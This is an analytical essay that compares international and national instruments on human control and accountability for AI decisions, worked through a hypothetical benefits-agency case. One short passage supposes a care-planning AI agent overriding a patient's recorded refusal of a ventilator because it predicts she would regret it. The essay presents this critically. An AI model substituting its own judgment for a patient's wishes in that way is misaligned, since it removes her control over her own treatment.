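The first of six principles in the World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) is to protect human autonomy. People should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. How much oversight a system needs may depend on its risks, but clinicians should be able to override it.

This principle covers minor decisions as well as fatal ones because it rests on a different reason, patients' right to decide what happens to their own bodies. A machine that chose a harmless cream for someone against her wishes would violate that right. However, "control" is looser than "decide", so a hospital can choose which tasks to leave to software, and an implanted defibrillator is allowed. Under paragraph 123 of UNESCO's Recommendation, humans should take the final decision on treatment. That seems to forbid the defibrillator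 unless programming it counts as the final decision.

Patients also set policies in advance through advance care planning, in which they record which treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Relatives and doctors later interpret these wishes. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, discuss prototypes of AI agents that would represent such patients. Participants asked whether an agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision. They were wary of systems that seemed to refine or reinterpret what they had said, and preferred ones with clear limits. Sim and Choo think a carefully bounded agent could ease the burden on relatives in a crisis, but only if everyone knows who ultimately decides.

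The participants' question raises a problem with relying on accuracy here. An agent might correctly predict that most patients with a certain illness come to regret refusing a ventilator. If it overrode one patient's refusal, it would replace her policy with its own, and she could no longer object.

### Courts

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) follow a survey of judges, lawyers and other court professionals, in which 44% had used AI tools for work but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their organisations. Under UNESCO's guidelines, AI tools may help with research and drafting, but judges should not hand over their own judgement, and they remain responsible for what they sign.

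In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an insurer should pay for an autistic boy's therapy. He ruled for the boy and included answers from ChatGPT in the ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and let the decision stand, because the judge had reached it before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's reasoning.

The guidelines apply to a dispute over a small debt as much as to a case that could end in a prison or death sentence. An appeal court can correct a wrong ruling on a debt by ordering a refund, so irreversibility can't be why the guidelines cover such disputes. The parties are entitled to a hearing before an independent judge who listens to their arguments and gives reasons, and a machine's answer would not give them that hearing even if it were correct.

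This protection may reach Marta late. If her landlord sues over the unpaid rent, a judge will decide whether she loses her flat, and UNESCO's member states wanted a person to make that kind of decision. But the judge will rule on whether she paid, and she didn't. She missed the rent because of a mistake in an earlier decision, which looked easy to reverse and which the agency had left to its model.

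## How other non-binding instruments word the limit

The texts on weapons, health care and courts do not cover the decision that stopped Marta's payment. The general texts on AI ethics do, because they were written to apply to a benefits office as well as a bank or a car maker. Almost all of them make people accountable for AI systems, but fewer reserve any decisions for people. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard compared 36 sets of AI principles, and UNESCO's secretariat passed the results on to its own experts in April 2020. Accountability appeared in 35 of the documents (97%), and human control, meaning that important decisions remain subject to human review, appeared in 25 (69%). At least ten documents therefore require somebody to answer for an AI system without reserving any decision for human review.

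### Control, the decision or responsibility

A Chinese state committee on AI governance issued ethical norms on 25 September 2021, two months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. Under the norms, as translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, people must ensure that AI is "always under human control". Humans have the right to accept or reject AI services, to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system, and to terminate its operation at any time. They are also "the ultimately responsible entities".

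A second translation, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, has "meaningful human control" and "ultimate liable subjects" instead. In English this wording changes the requirements, because a supervisor with an off switch doesn't necessarily have meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, and liability doesn't require fault. The Chinese text probably supports neither distinction, since the South China Morning Post also translated the phrase about control without "meaningful", and the Chinese word *zeren* covers both responsibility and liability.

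The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of public deliberation among citizens, experts, officials and companies. It requires a human being to take the final decision, "where time and circumstance permit", on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and that decision should be free and informed. This requirement covers much more than the "final human determination" in UNESCO's text, because it applies whether or not the effect can be undone. The qualifier about time also allows for the implanted defibrillator, which UNESCO's wording seems to rule out. The decision to kill is the only one without a qualifier, and people must always make it.

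The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation mainly reserves accountability to humans, and its principles do not explicitly forbid ceding a decision to an AI system. It says that "AI actors", those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, should be accountable for the system's proper functioning. They should also put in place safeguards suited to the context, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight".

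The European Commission's expert group on AI also asked for oversight without reserving the decision for a person. European Commission (2019) announced the group's guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft received more than 500 comments. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the requirement that AI systems should support human decision-making and "allow for human oversight". The guidelines also describe three forms of oversight: a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system while it runs, or decide when and how to use it. The group considered the first form impossible or undesirable in many cases. The agency's overnight run, with a supervisor who can reverse the stops, would count as the second.

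Some older texts are stricter. In 2017, UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, proposed that machines keep the legal status of tools and that legal persons retain control and responsibility "at all times". Even this wording wouldn't guarantee Marta a caseworker, because the agency is a legal person and could claim to keep control through its rules and its off switch.

### Who has to act, and how firmly

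The Montréal Declaration uses the firmest verbs, but hardly anyone has to follow them. Its "must" applies to politicians and to any person, organization or company that "wishes to take part in the responsible development" of AI, so a supplier without that wish could say that the declaration doesn't apply to it.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, is at the other end. It was adopted without a vote on 21 March. According to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text. The Assembly "encourages" states and other stakeholders to develop rules for AI, as IISD (2024) quotes it. It also encourages human oversight, for example through the review of automated decisions.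 Where appropriate, people could also get a human decision instead, or redress and accountability if an automated decision harms them. A government could follow this advice by offering Marta any one of these.

In these examples, the verb generally gets weaker as more governments have to agree on it. No government had to approve "must" in Montréal, one government's committee wrote "ensure", the OECD's members agreed on "should", and the whole UN membership agreed on "encourages". But the number of governments can't be the whole explanation, because almost as many states accepted UNESCO's "can never".

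In June 2019, the digital economy ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, adopted "non-binding" principles drawn from the OECD's (G20, 2019). In the annex containing the principles, the G20 "supports" the first section, which mostly sets out duties for AI actors, but only "takes note of" the second, which makes recommendations to governments. This distinction makes little difference to Marta, because her agency is an AI actor and the first section covers both accountability and human determination.

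The wording can also leave unclear who has a duty. When the EU group writes that "AI systems should" allow for oversight, the subject is a machine, so the reader has to work out whether the supplier or the agency must ensure this. China's norms consist largely of commands without a subject, but an earlier article lists the people and organisations they cover, including those that make AI policy or develop, sell, buy or operate AI. The norms therefore cover both the head of payments and the ministry above her.

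Naming the responsible parties doesn't always make it clear who must answer for harm. In 2017 UNESCO's advisory commission COMEST assigned responsibility for robots to "the designer, manufacturer, seller, user, and the State". Each of these five could tell an injured person that the others were responsible. The OECD instead holds actors accountable according to their role, as UNESCO does in paragraph 42, which leaves the same room for dispute. JD Supra's *AI Watch* adds that whether AI actors must comply with the OECD principles depends on how each adhering state implements them.

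| Text | Who should act | What people keep | Verb | Main qualifier | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | Anyone who wishes to develop AI responsibly; politicians | The final decision; responsibility | "must" | "where time and circumstance permit" | "Only human beings" |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | The possibility of oversight | "should" | A choice among forms of oversight | Nobody in particular |
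| G20, 2019 | AI actors | A capacity for human determination; accountability | "should" | "appropriate to the context" | AI actors, by role |
| China's norms, 2021 | Those who manage, develop, supply or use AI | Control; ultimate responsibility | "ensure", "insist" | None | Humans, with each party's duties still to define |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Adhering states; AI actors | A capacity for agency and oversight; accountability | "should" | "appropriate to the context" | AI actors, by role |
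| UN General Assembly, 2024 | States and other stakeholders | Oversight, for example by review | "encourages" | Where appropriate | Nobody in particular |

### What the OECD changed

When ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, its example of a safeguard was "capacity for human determination". The G20 copied this phrase. In 2024 the OECD replaced it with "capacity for human agency and oversight", which is close to the heading the EU experts had used for their own requirement.

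"Determination" can mean deciding a case or running one's own life, and the surrounding sentence, which is about freedom, dignity and autonomy, doesn't make clear which is meant. "Oversight" is clearer but easier to satisfy, since a supervisor who watches the overnight run is overseeing it even if she never decides anything. The change weakens the text only slightly, because the old wording listed only a *capacity* for determination, and only as one example of a safeguard.

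A new clause may matter more. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's background note describes this as happening "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so an automatic cut-off would comply. Such a cut-off could be useful at the benefits agency. Software that froze the run whenever the number of stops doubled overnight would catch a faulty payroll update before any supervisor was awake.

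The OECD also moved its provision on traceability from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. Under it, AI actors should keep track of data, processes and decisions so that they can respond to inquiries. This covers the informing stage in Bovens's account of accountability, but the OECD doesn't mention a forum or consequences.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The definition implied that somebody had chosen the goal and could explain it. Since November 2023, the objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The new wording fits systems that learn their goals from data, and it prevents an operator from arguing that the principles don't apply because nobody defined the objective. But a reader can no longer infer from the definition that a person set the goal.

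### Three wordings applied to Marta's payment

If the agency uses the intervention arrangement, the run stops Marta's payment at two in the morning, and a supervisor who arrives at eight can reverse it. The OECD's text, the Montréal Declaration and China's norms lead to different results in this case.

Under the OECD's text, the agency can probably keep this arrangement. It has oversight, and it can argue that reversing a payment the next morning suits the context. After Marta loses her money, she should receive information that enables her to challenge the output, and the records should be good enough to show the duplicate filing. The agency and the supplier are each accountable according to their role, but the supplier could argue that its model met the standard of "proper functioning" because it calculated the score correctly from the wage records it received. The ombudsman would then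 have to hold the agency accountable for trusting those records without screening them.

The Montréal wording rules out this arrangement. Losing housing support affects Marta's quality of life, and a check on her income can wait a day, so a person must decide before the payment stops. Adding an approval queue isn't enough. One caseworker handling 6,000 notices in 20 working days would have 84 seconds for each, and can hardly make an informed decision in that time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same notices need 1,000 hours of work, or about seven caseworkers. The agency might reply that its budget is a "circumstance" that doesn't permit this. But accepting that reply would mean the rule never applies to an office that has dismissed its staff, so the qualifier makes more sense if it refers to emergencies.

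If a caseworker read her payslips, Marta would probably keep her money, but she would be worse off if the caseworker missed the mistake. According to the declaration, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations, which suggests that the caseworker is responsible. But under another clause, if an AI system that has proved reliable and was used as intended does harm, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on the people involved in developing or using it. The supplier and the head of payments could both rely on that clause. The caseworker might try to as well, but she made the final decision, so she, not the system, arguably caused the harm. This wording could make the caseworker a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

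To its credit, though, the clause acknowledges Matthias's responsibility gap without claiming to close it. It also covers only blame, so it doesn't excuse the agency from repaying Marta, although the declaration's principle on responsibility doesn't require repayment either.

China's norms require that somebody be able to halt the system at any time. Nobody at the agency can do so at two in the morning, so the current arrangement fails. The agency could easily fix this by holding the night's stops until the supervisor has arrived, but no one would have to read Marta's file, and the model would still decide her case.

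The norms give humans the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, which might offer her another way out. If that right belongs to her, she can ask for a person to handle her file, which neither of the other texts offers. But the wording also fits the agency, which uses the software, and then the right is only the agency's freedom not to buy it. The norms are unusually direct that, after the loss, people should not avoid investigations or evade their responsibilities, so the head of payments couldn't send the ombudsman away with "the system decided". Under a later article, suppliers should also prepare plans for compensating losses.

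The wording that best protects Marta's payment may result in a junior employee being blamed. The ombudsman gets the best records under the wording that protects her payment least. A government that copied a single sentence from any of these instruments would therefore meet only some of Marta's needs.

### The case for vague wording

Phrases like "appropriate to the context" frustrate readers who want to know what is allowed. The OECD defends general wording by arguing that AI changes quickly, and it aimed for a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Its revisions give this some support, since the sentence that makes AI actors accountable stayed almost unchanged, while the much more exact definition of an AI system was changed in less than five years. A sceptic could answer that the sentence survived because it requires so little that no new technology could conflict with it.

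*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, makes a more general case for loose terms. Precise commitments take longer to negotiate, and governments may refuse to sign them if they can't foresee the effects. Looser terms let governments agree earlier, find out how an arrangement works, and tighten it later. The UN resolution fits this description. The Assembly adopted it without a vote only 16 months after the release of ChatGPT, and governments that agree on little else let it pass. States that already automate tax assessments or parking fines would surely have resisted a requirement that a person take every final decision.

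General wording also leaves room for legitimate differences between countries. A country with many trained caseworkers can have them check every decision to stop a benefit, while a poorer one may have to choose between an automated benefit and none. The wording "appropriate to the context" lets both subscribe to the same principle.

### The case against it

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep moral and political disagreement. It returns when developers have to turn a word like "fairness" into a design, and the principle gives them little help. Similarly, the supplier, the agency and Marta can all accept that humans are responsible for AI systems and still dispute who should have screened for duplicate records.

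Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, thought the vagueness of the group's guidelines was deliberate. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article from April 2019, he wrote that he and a colleague had the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and other members insisted on removing the phrase, and the final guidelines contain only "critical concerns". The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instead reports that stakeholders welcomed the guidelines' practical nature and concrete guidance. Both accounts can be true, because the guidelines include a long, practical list of questions that developers can ask about their systems, but no answer requires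 a developer to stop.

The main objection to vague wording is that nobody can test compliance with it. An auditor applying the OECD's principles to the benefits agency can ask whether its oversight is appropriate to the context, but if the agency says yes, she has no basis in the text for disagreeing. Under the Montréal Declaration, she can count the payments that stopped without a human decision, and under China's norms, she can ask someone to halt the run on a Sunday night.

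These examples also suggest that a voluntary text can be precise. Abbott and Snidal treat the precision of a rule as separate from its legal force and from who interprets and applies it. States that refuse to be bound can still write down exactly what they think an agency should do. China's norms come closer to this than most. Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS told the South China Morning Post that they were the first "specification" on AI ethics from the Chinese government, which had previously issued only "high-level principles". But CSET points out that they contain no penalties or method of enforcement, so an agency that failed the Sunday-night test might face only embarrassment.

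A precise rule can also require the wrong thing. "A human must approve every stop" is easy to audit, but a caseworker with 300 notices in her queue can comply every day without reviewing them carefully. A vaguer requirement for *appropriate* oversight at least leaves open whether such approval is adequate.

It would probably be better to combine a general standard with a few checkable duties. Drafters could let each agency decide how much human review its errors justify, but require it to publish the kind of justification Green proposes, name the official who signed it, and report how many stops its reviewers reverse. None of this depends on a particular technology, so it should age no faster than the OECD's sentence on accountability. States might resist the reporting because it would let others compare them. Even the vague phrase has some use when a person with authority asks about it.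 If an ombudsman demands to know why a supervisor at eight in the morning is appropriate, when a caseworker the afternoon before would have caught the mistake, the agency has to give a reason she can judge. But she needs the power to demand an answer, and neither the OECD's principles nor the UN resolution gives her that power.

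## What gives a voluntary principle effect

An ombudsman's power to demand answers comes from national law. UNESCO's members adopted their text "on a voluntary basis" and did not promise to create such a power. A principle without legal force can still change what an agency does, but only if someone with authority over the agency acts on it, such as a minister, a purchasing officer, a professional body, a legislator or a judge.

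### Reports and readiness assessments

The weakest way to give a voluntary principle effect is the periodic report that member states must submit to UNESCO. Each government describes its own conduct, and UNESCO can't penalise it for having done nothing, so the report covers only part of the informing stage in Bovens's account of accountability.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) goes into more detail, with a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team and writes a country report, which UNESCO does not use to rank countries. A few questions bear on Marta's case. They are about whether the government tells people when AI systems make decisions about them in public services, whether there is a law on redress for harm caused by AI, whether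 courts or regulators can use that law to find out how a system works, and whether there is a special approval process for buying AI systems. But no question in the legal section is about who must answer for an automated decision or whether a person must take it, so a government could complete that section without considering paragraph 36.

UNESCO's deputy head said at a forum in Riyadh in September 2026 that 58 countries had completed the assessment and that UNESCO was working with 78 on AI policy, according to Arab News' *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* (2026). Higher figures for the assessment probably include countries that have only started it. UNESCO also launched a revised questionnaire and a synthesis of 55 country reports there, which TG&VN's *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI* describes.

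In India, the assessors recommended a review of whether existing laws can deal with harm from AI, and a repository of AI incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*. In Laos, they found uneven access to technology, limited skills and gaps in research. These findings describe a country's starting point. To learn whether the assessment changed anyone's conduct, somebody would have to check later whether, for instance, more agencies had named a responsible official. For nearly every law on its list, UNESCO asks governments whether anyone has assessed how well the law works, and it should ask the same about its own assessment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes implementation as still at an early stage and includes "accountability" among the concepts that remain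 open to interpretation.

Some governments do use the results. Laos announced in January 2026 that the findings would guide its national AI strategy, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). In Chile, UNESCO spent a year working with the government on recommendations for updating its national AI policy. Chile published a new policy in May 2024 and sent an AI bill to its Congress. UNESCO presented both as following its advice, but the government may already have wanted to legislate and welcomed the support.

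### Questions for a purchasing officer

The tool most relevant to a benefits office is UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire for officials who buy AI systems. Global Partners Digital (2021) thought the negotiated Recommendation was still too weak on oversight and wanted it to cover every decision that may have legal effects. But the organization counted the plan for this assessment among the most significant results of the talks.

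The section on oversight repeats that AI systems can never replace ultimate human responsibility and follows this with the question "Who bears such responsibility in your project team?" Buyers must also state whether the system has authority to make decisions that affect people and, if so, whether those decisions undergo meaningful human oversight before they take effect. Other questions cover who can override the system, whether it can make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to criticise, and how long it takes to correct a wrong decision.

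Under the intervention arrangement, the head of payments would have to write that the run stops payments at night and a supervisor looks at them in the morning. The section has no pass mark, so she could write this and buy the system anyway. But if Marta complained, the ombudsman could start from a document in which the agency described the risk and named a person. If the agency published the completed form, as UNESCO encourages, Marta's lawyer could read it too.

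UNESCO suggests sending some of the questions to bidders and using the answers to choose a supplier or draft the contract. This can turn a voluntary principle into a legal duty without a new law. If the supplier promises in the contract that its model will detect duplicate wage records, and the model doesn't, the agency can claim for breach. Marta normally can't, because she isn't a party to the contract, and the agency may prefer not to sue if a trial would draw attention to its own 0.9 threshold. A small agency buying a standard product may not get the promise at all.

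### Internal rules and professional duties

A government can also bind its own departments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, sorted decisions into four levels of impact. At the two lower levels, where effects are reversible and fairly short, software could decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where effects are often difficult to reverse or irreversible, a human had to make the final decision. UNESCO's members wrote a similar limit into paragraph 26 two years later, but Canadian departments had to follow the directive and publish the assessment that produced the level. The directive would have had the same problem as paragraph 26 in Marta's case, because an official who thinks of a stopped payment as one bank transfer will put it at a low level, and one who thinks of a lost flat will put it higher.

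Professional duties can be stricter because they attach to a person. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He didn't need a principle about AI, because the rules on court filings already made lawyers responsible for what they sign.

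Software engineers have no equivalent in most countries. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but non-members can ignore it. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code's effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work and told some of them to consider the code. It made no observable difference to their answers. People may act differently at work than in invented dilemmas, and a code may give an engineer something to cite when she refuses an order. Still, the result is a bad sign for principles that depend on people reading them.

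### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is binding, but it restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. For years, a company that calculated a score could argue that its customer made the decision, and the customer could argue that a member of staff did. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the company's argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

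A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the result. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

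The Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank that takes the final step can't explain the score, and the agency that can explain it would have no duty to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the person affected doesn't have to invoke it first.

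The supplier of Marta's model might argue that it only delivered a score and the agency chose what to do with it. The judgment answers that argument. If the supplier calculates the scores itself and the agency follows nearly all of them, both may have to justify what they did. The judgment is less relevant to a caseworker who approves notices inside the agency, since it concerned a score passed between organisations. The reasoning seems to extend to her, because a signature that never changes the result leaves the same gap, but the court did not decide that.

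It also did not define "draws strongly". The natural measure, how often the recipient follows the score, can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 proposed stops are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 990 and someone who reads nothing approves all 1,000. The approval rates are similar, although a human makes the decision only in the first case. A court would also have to consider how much time the reviewer had and what she could see.

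The prohibition has exceptions. For example, a national law can authorise a benefits agency to automate decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. According to the judgment, these include at least the right to human intervention, to put one's case and to challenge the decision, as well as measures to correct the causes of inaccurate data. Those measures would oblige the agency to screen for duplicate wages, as Huq would have it do. So even under this binding rule, a person might review Marta's case only after her payment had stopped.

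In February 2025 the court also ruled on trade secrets, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

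### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifically covers cases like Marta's. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider, here the supplier, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep logs for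 at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, Marta could ask the agency to explain the part the system played.

For most high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to decide the individual case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An overnight run with a competent supervisor could therefore comply. An approval queue that left the caseworker 84 seconds per notice might not, because a regulator could say she lacked the necessary support. This improves on "appropriate to the context", since the regulator can inspect her workload and demand changes. But the Act requires only that overseers be *able* to notice and correct mistakes, and the evidence on overseers gives little reason to assume they will.

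Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined, so a government could exempt Marta's agency.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in products like machinery and medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with high-risk systems they were already using. Until the postponed duties apply, Article 22 is the stronger of the two European protections for Marta.

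### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. The convention is a treaty, so states that ratify it must have measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for harm that AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When a system significantly affects people's human rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". That wording covers decisions a caseworker made by relying on an AI system's score as well as decisions the system made automatically.

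However, the duties are broad, and each state chooses how to meet them. The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies a state may take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's principles. The convention exempts activities that protect national security and doesn't cover national defence. Marta couldn't sue under it unless her country's law allowed that.

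A signature doesn't bind a state either. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it had not met that condition.

### Blaming the AI in court

Liability law comes closest to turning the principle that AI "can never replace" human responsibility into a binding rule, because it can require courts to disregard the excuse that the AI did it.

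California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused her harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah enacted a narrower rule in 2024, under which a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove her claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or point to somebody else's fault. The defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so Matthias's problem remains.

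The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further against manufacturers. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers still escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, a defence Matthias would recognise, although member states may restrict it.

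The directive still does not cover Marta. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped her, since it would have covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include financial loss. If she had shown that the agency or the supplier breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the output that harmed her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. National law still governs such claims, and in some countries it will be very hard to prove that a particular lapse caused a particular score.

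### Do principles delay laws or prepare them?

Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that governments and companies were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to legal rules. A company can choose, interpret and drop its own principles. Google promised in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, and Google removed it in February 2025. The sceptics add that a government can adopt UNESCO's text, complete an assessment and announce a strategy without changing anything for people in Marta's position.

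Defenders of non-binding principles reply that legislators and judges need words and ideas that others have already tested, and that states find it easier to agree on a law once they have agreed on a text. This can be checked, because laws and judgments usually show what legislators and judges relied on.

| Law or judgment | Voluntary text it cites or draws on | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019 | Seven principles, among them human agency and oversight |
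| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The OECD's principles, as updated in 2023 | The definition of an AI system |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court, 2024 | UNESCO's Recommendation, among others | Criteria for judges who use AI |
| SCHUFA judgment, 2023 | None | – |
| California's AB 316 | None | – |

The AI Act is good evidence for the defenders of voluntary principles. One of its recitals cites the expert group's guidelines and repeats their description of human oversight, and Article 14 makes oversight a legal duty. The Act also counts against the charge that such principles delay legislation. The Commission proposed it two years after the guidelines appeared in April 2019. The Commission might have moved faster without them, but nobody can show that. The postponement to 2027 came after the law had passed, and the Commission's main argument for it was that the technical standards were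 late. The sceptics have a better case in countries where principles and strategies exist and no law has followed.

The evidence is weaker on responsibility itself. The OECD's definition has passed into binding texts, but a definition alone does not oblige a government to do anything. The rules that do most to stop organisations from using a system to avoid responsibility, SCHUFA and AB 316, do not refer to any ethics text. The idea behind Article 22 is also much older than any of the AI principles, including UNESCO's. A French law of 1978 already prohibited court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour on the basis of automated processing.

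Colombia is the clearest case of a court using UNESCO's text. The Constitutional Court's ruling on the Cartagena judge who had consulted ChatGPT rested on the constitutional right to due process, and the court would probably have reached the same result without the Recommendation. But it also wanted to tell other judges how they may use such tools, and the constitution has no rules on chatbots, so the court drew on UNESCO's work and other ethics texts. Its criteria include human control and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning, which closely resembles paragraph 36. The court ordered the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, and the council did so in December 2024. The guidelines apply only to the courts and their staff, so a Colombian benefits agency that stopped payments overnight would not have to follow them.
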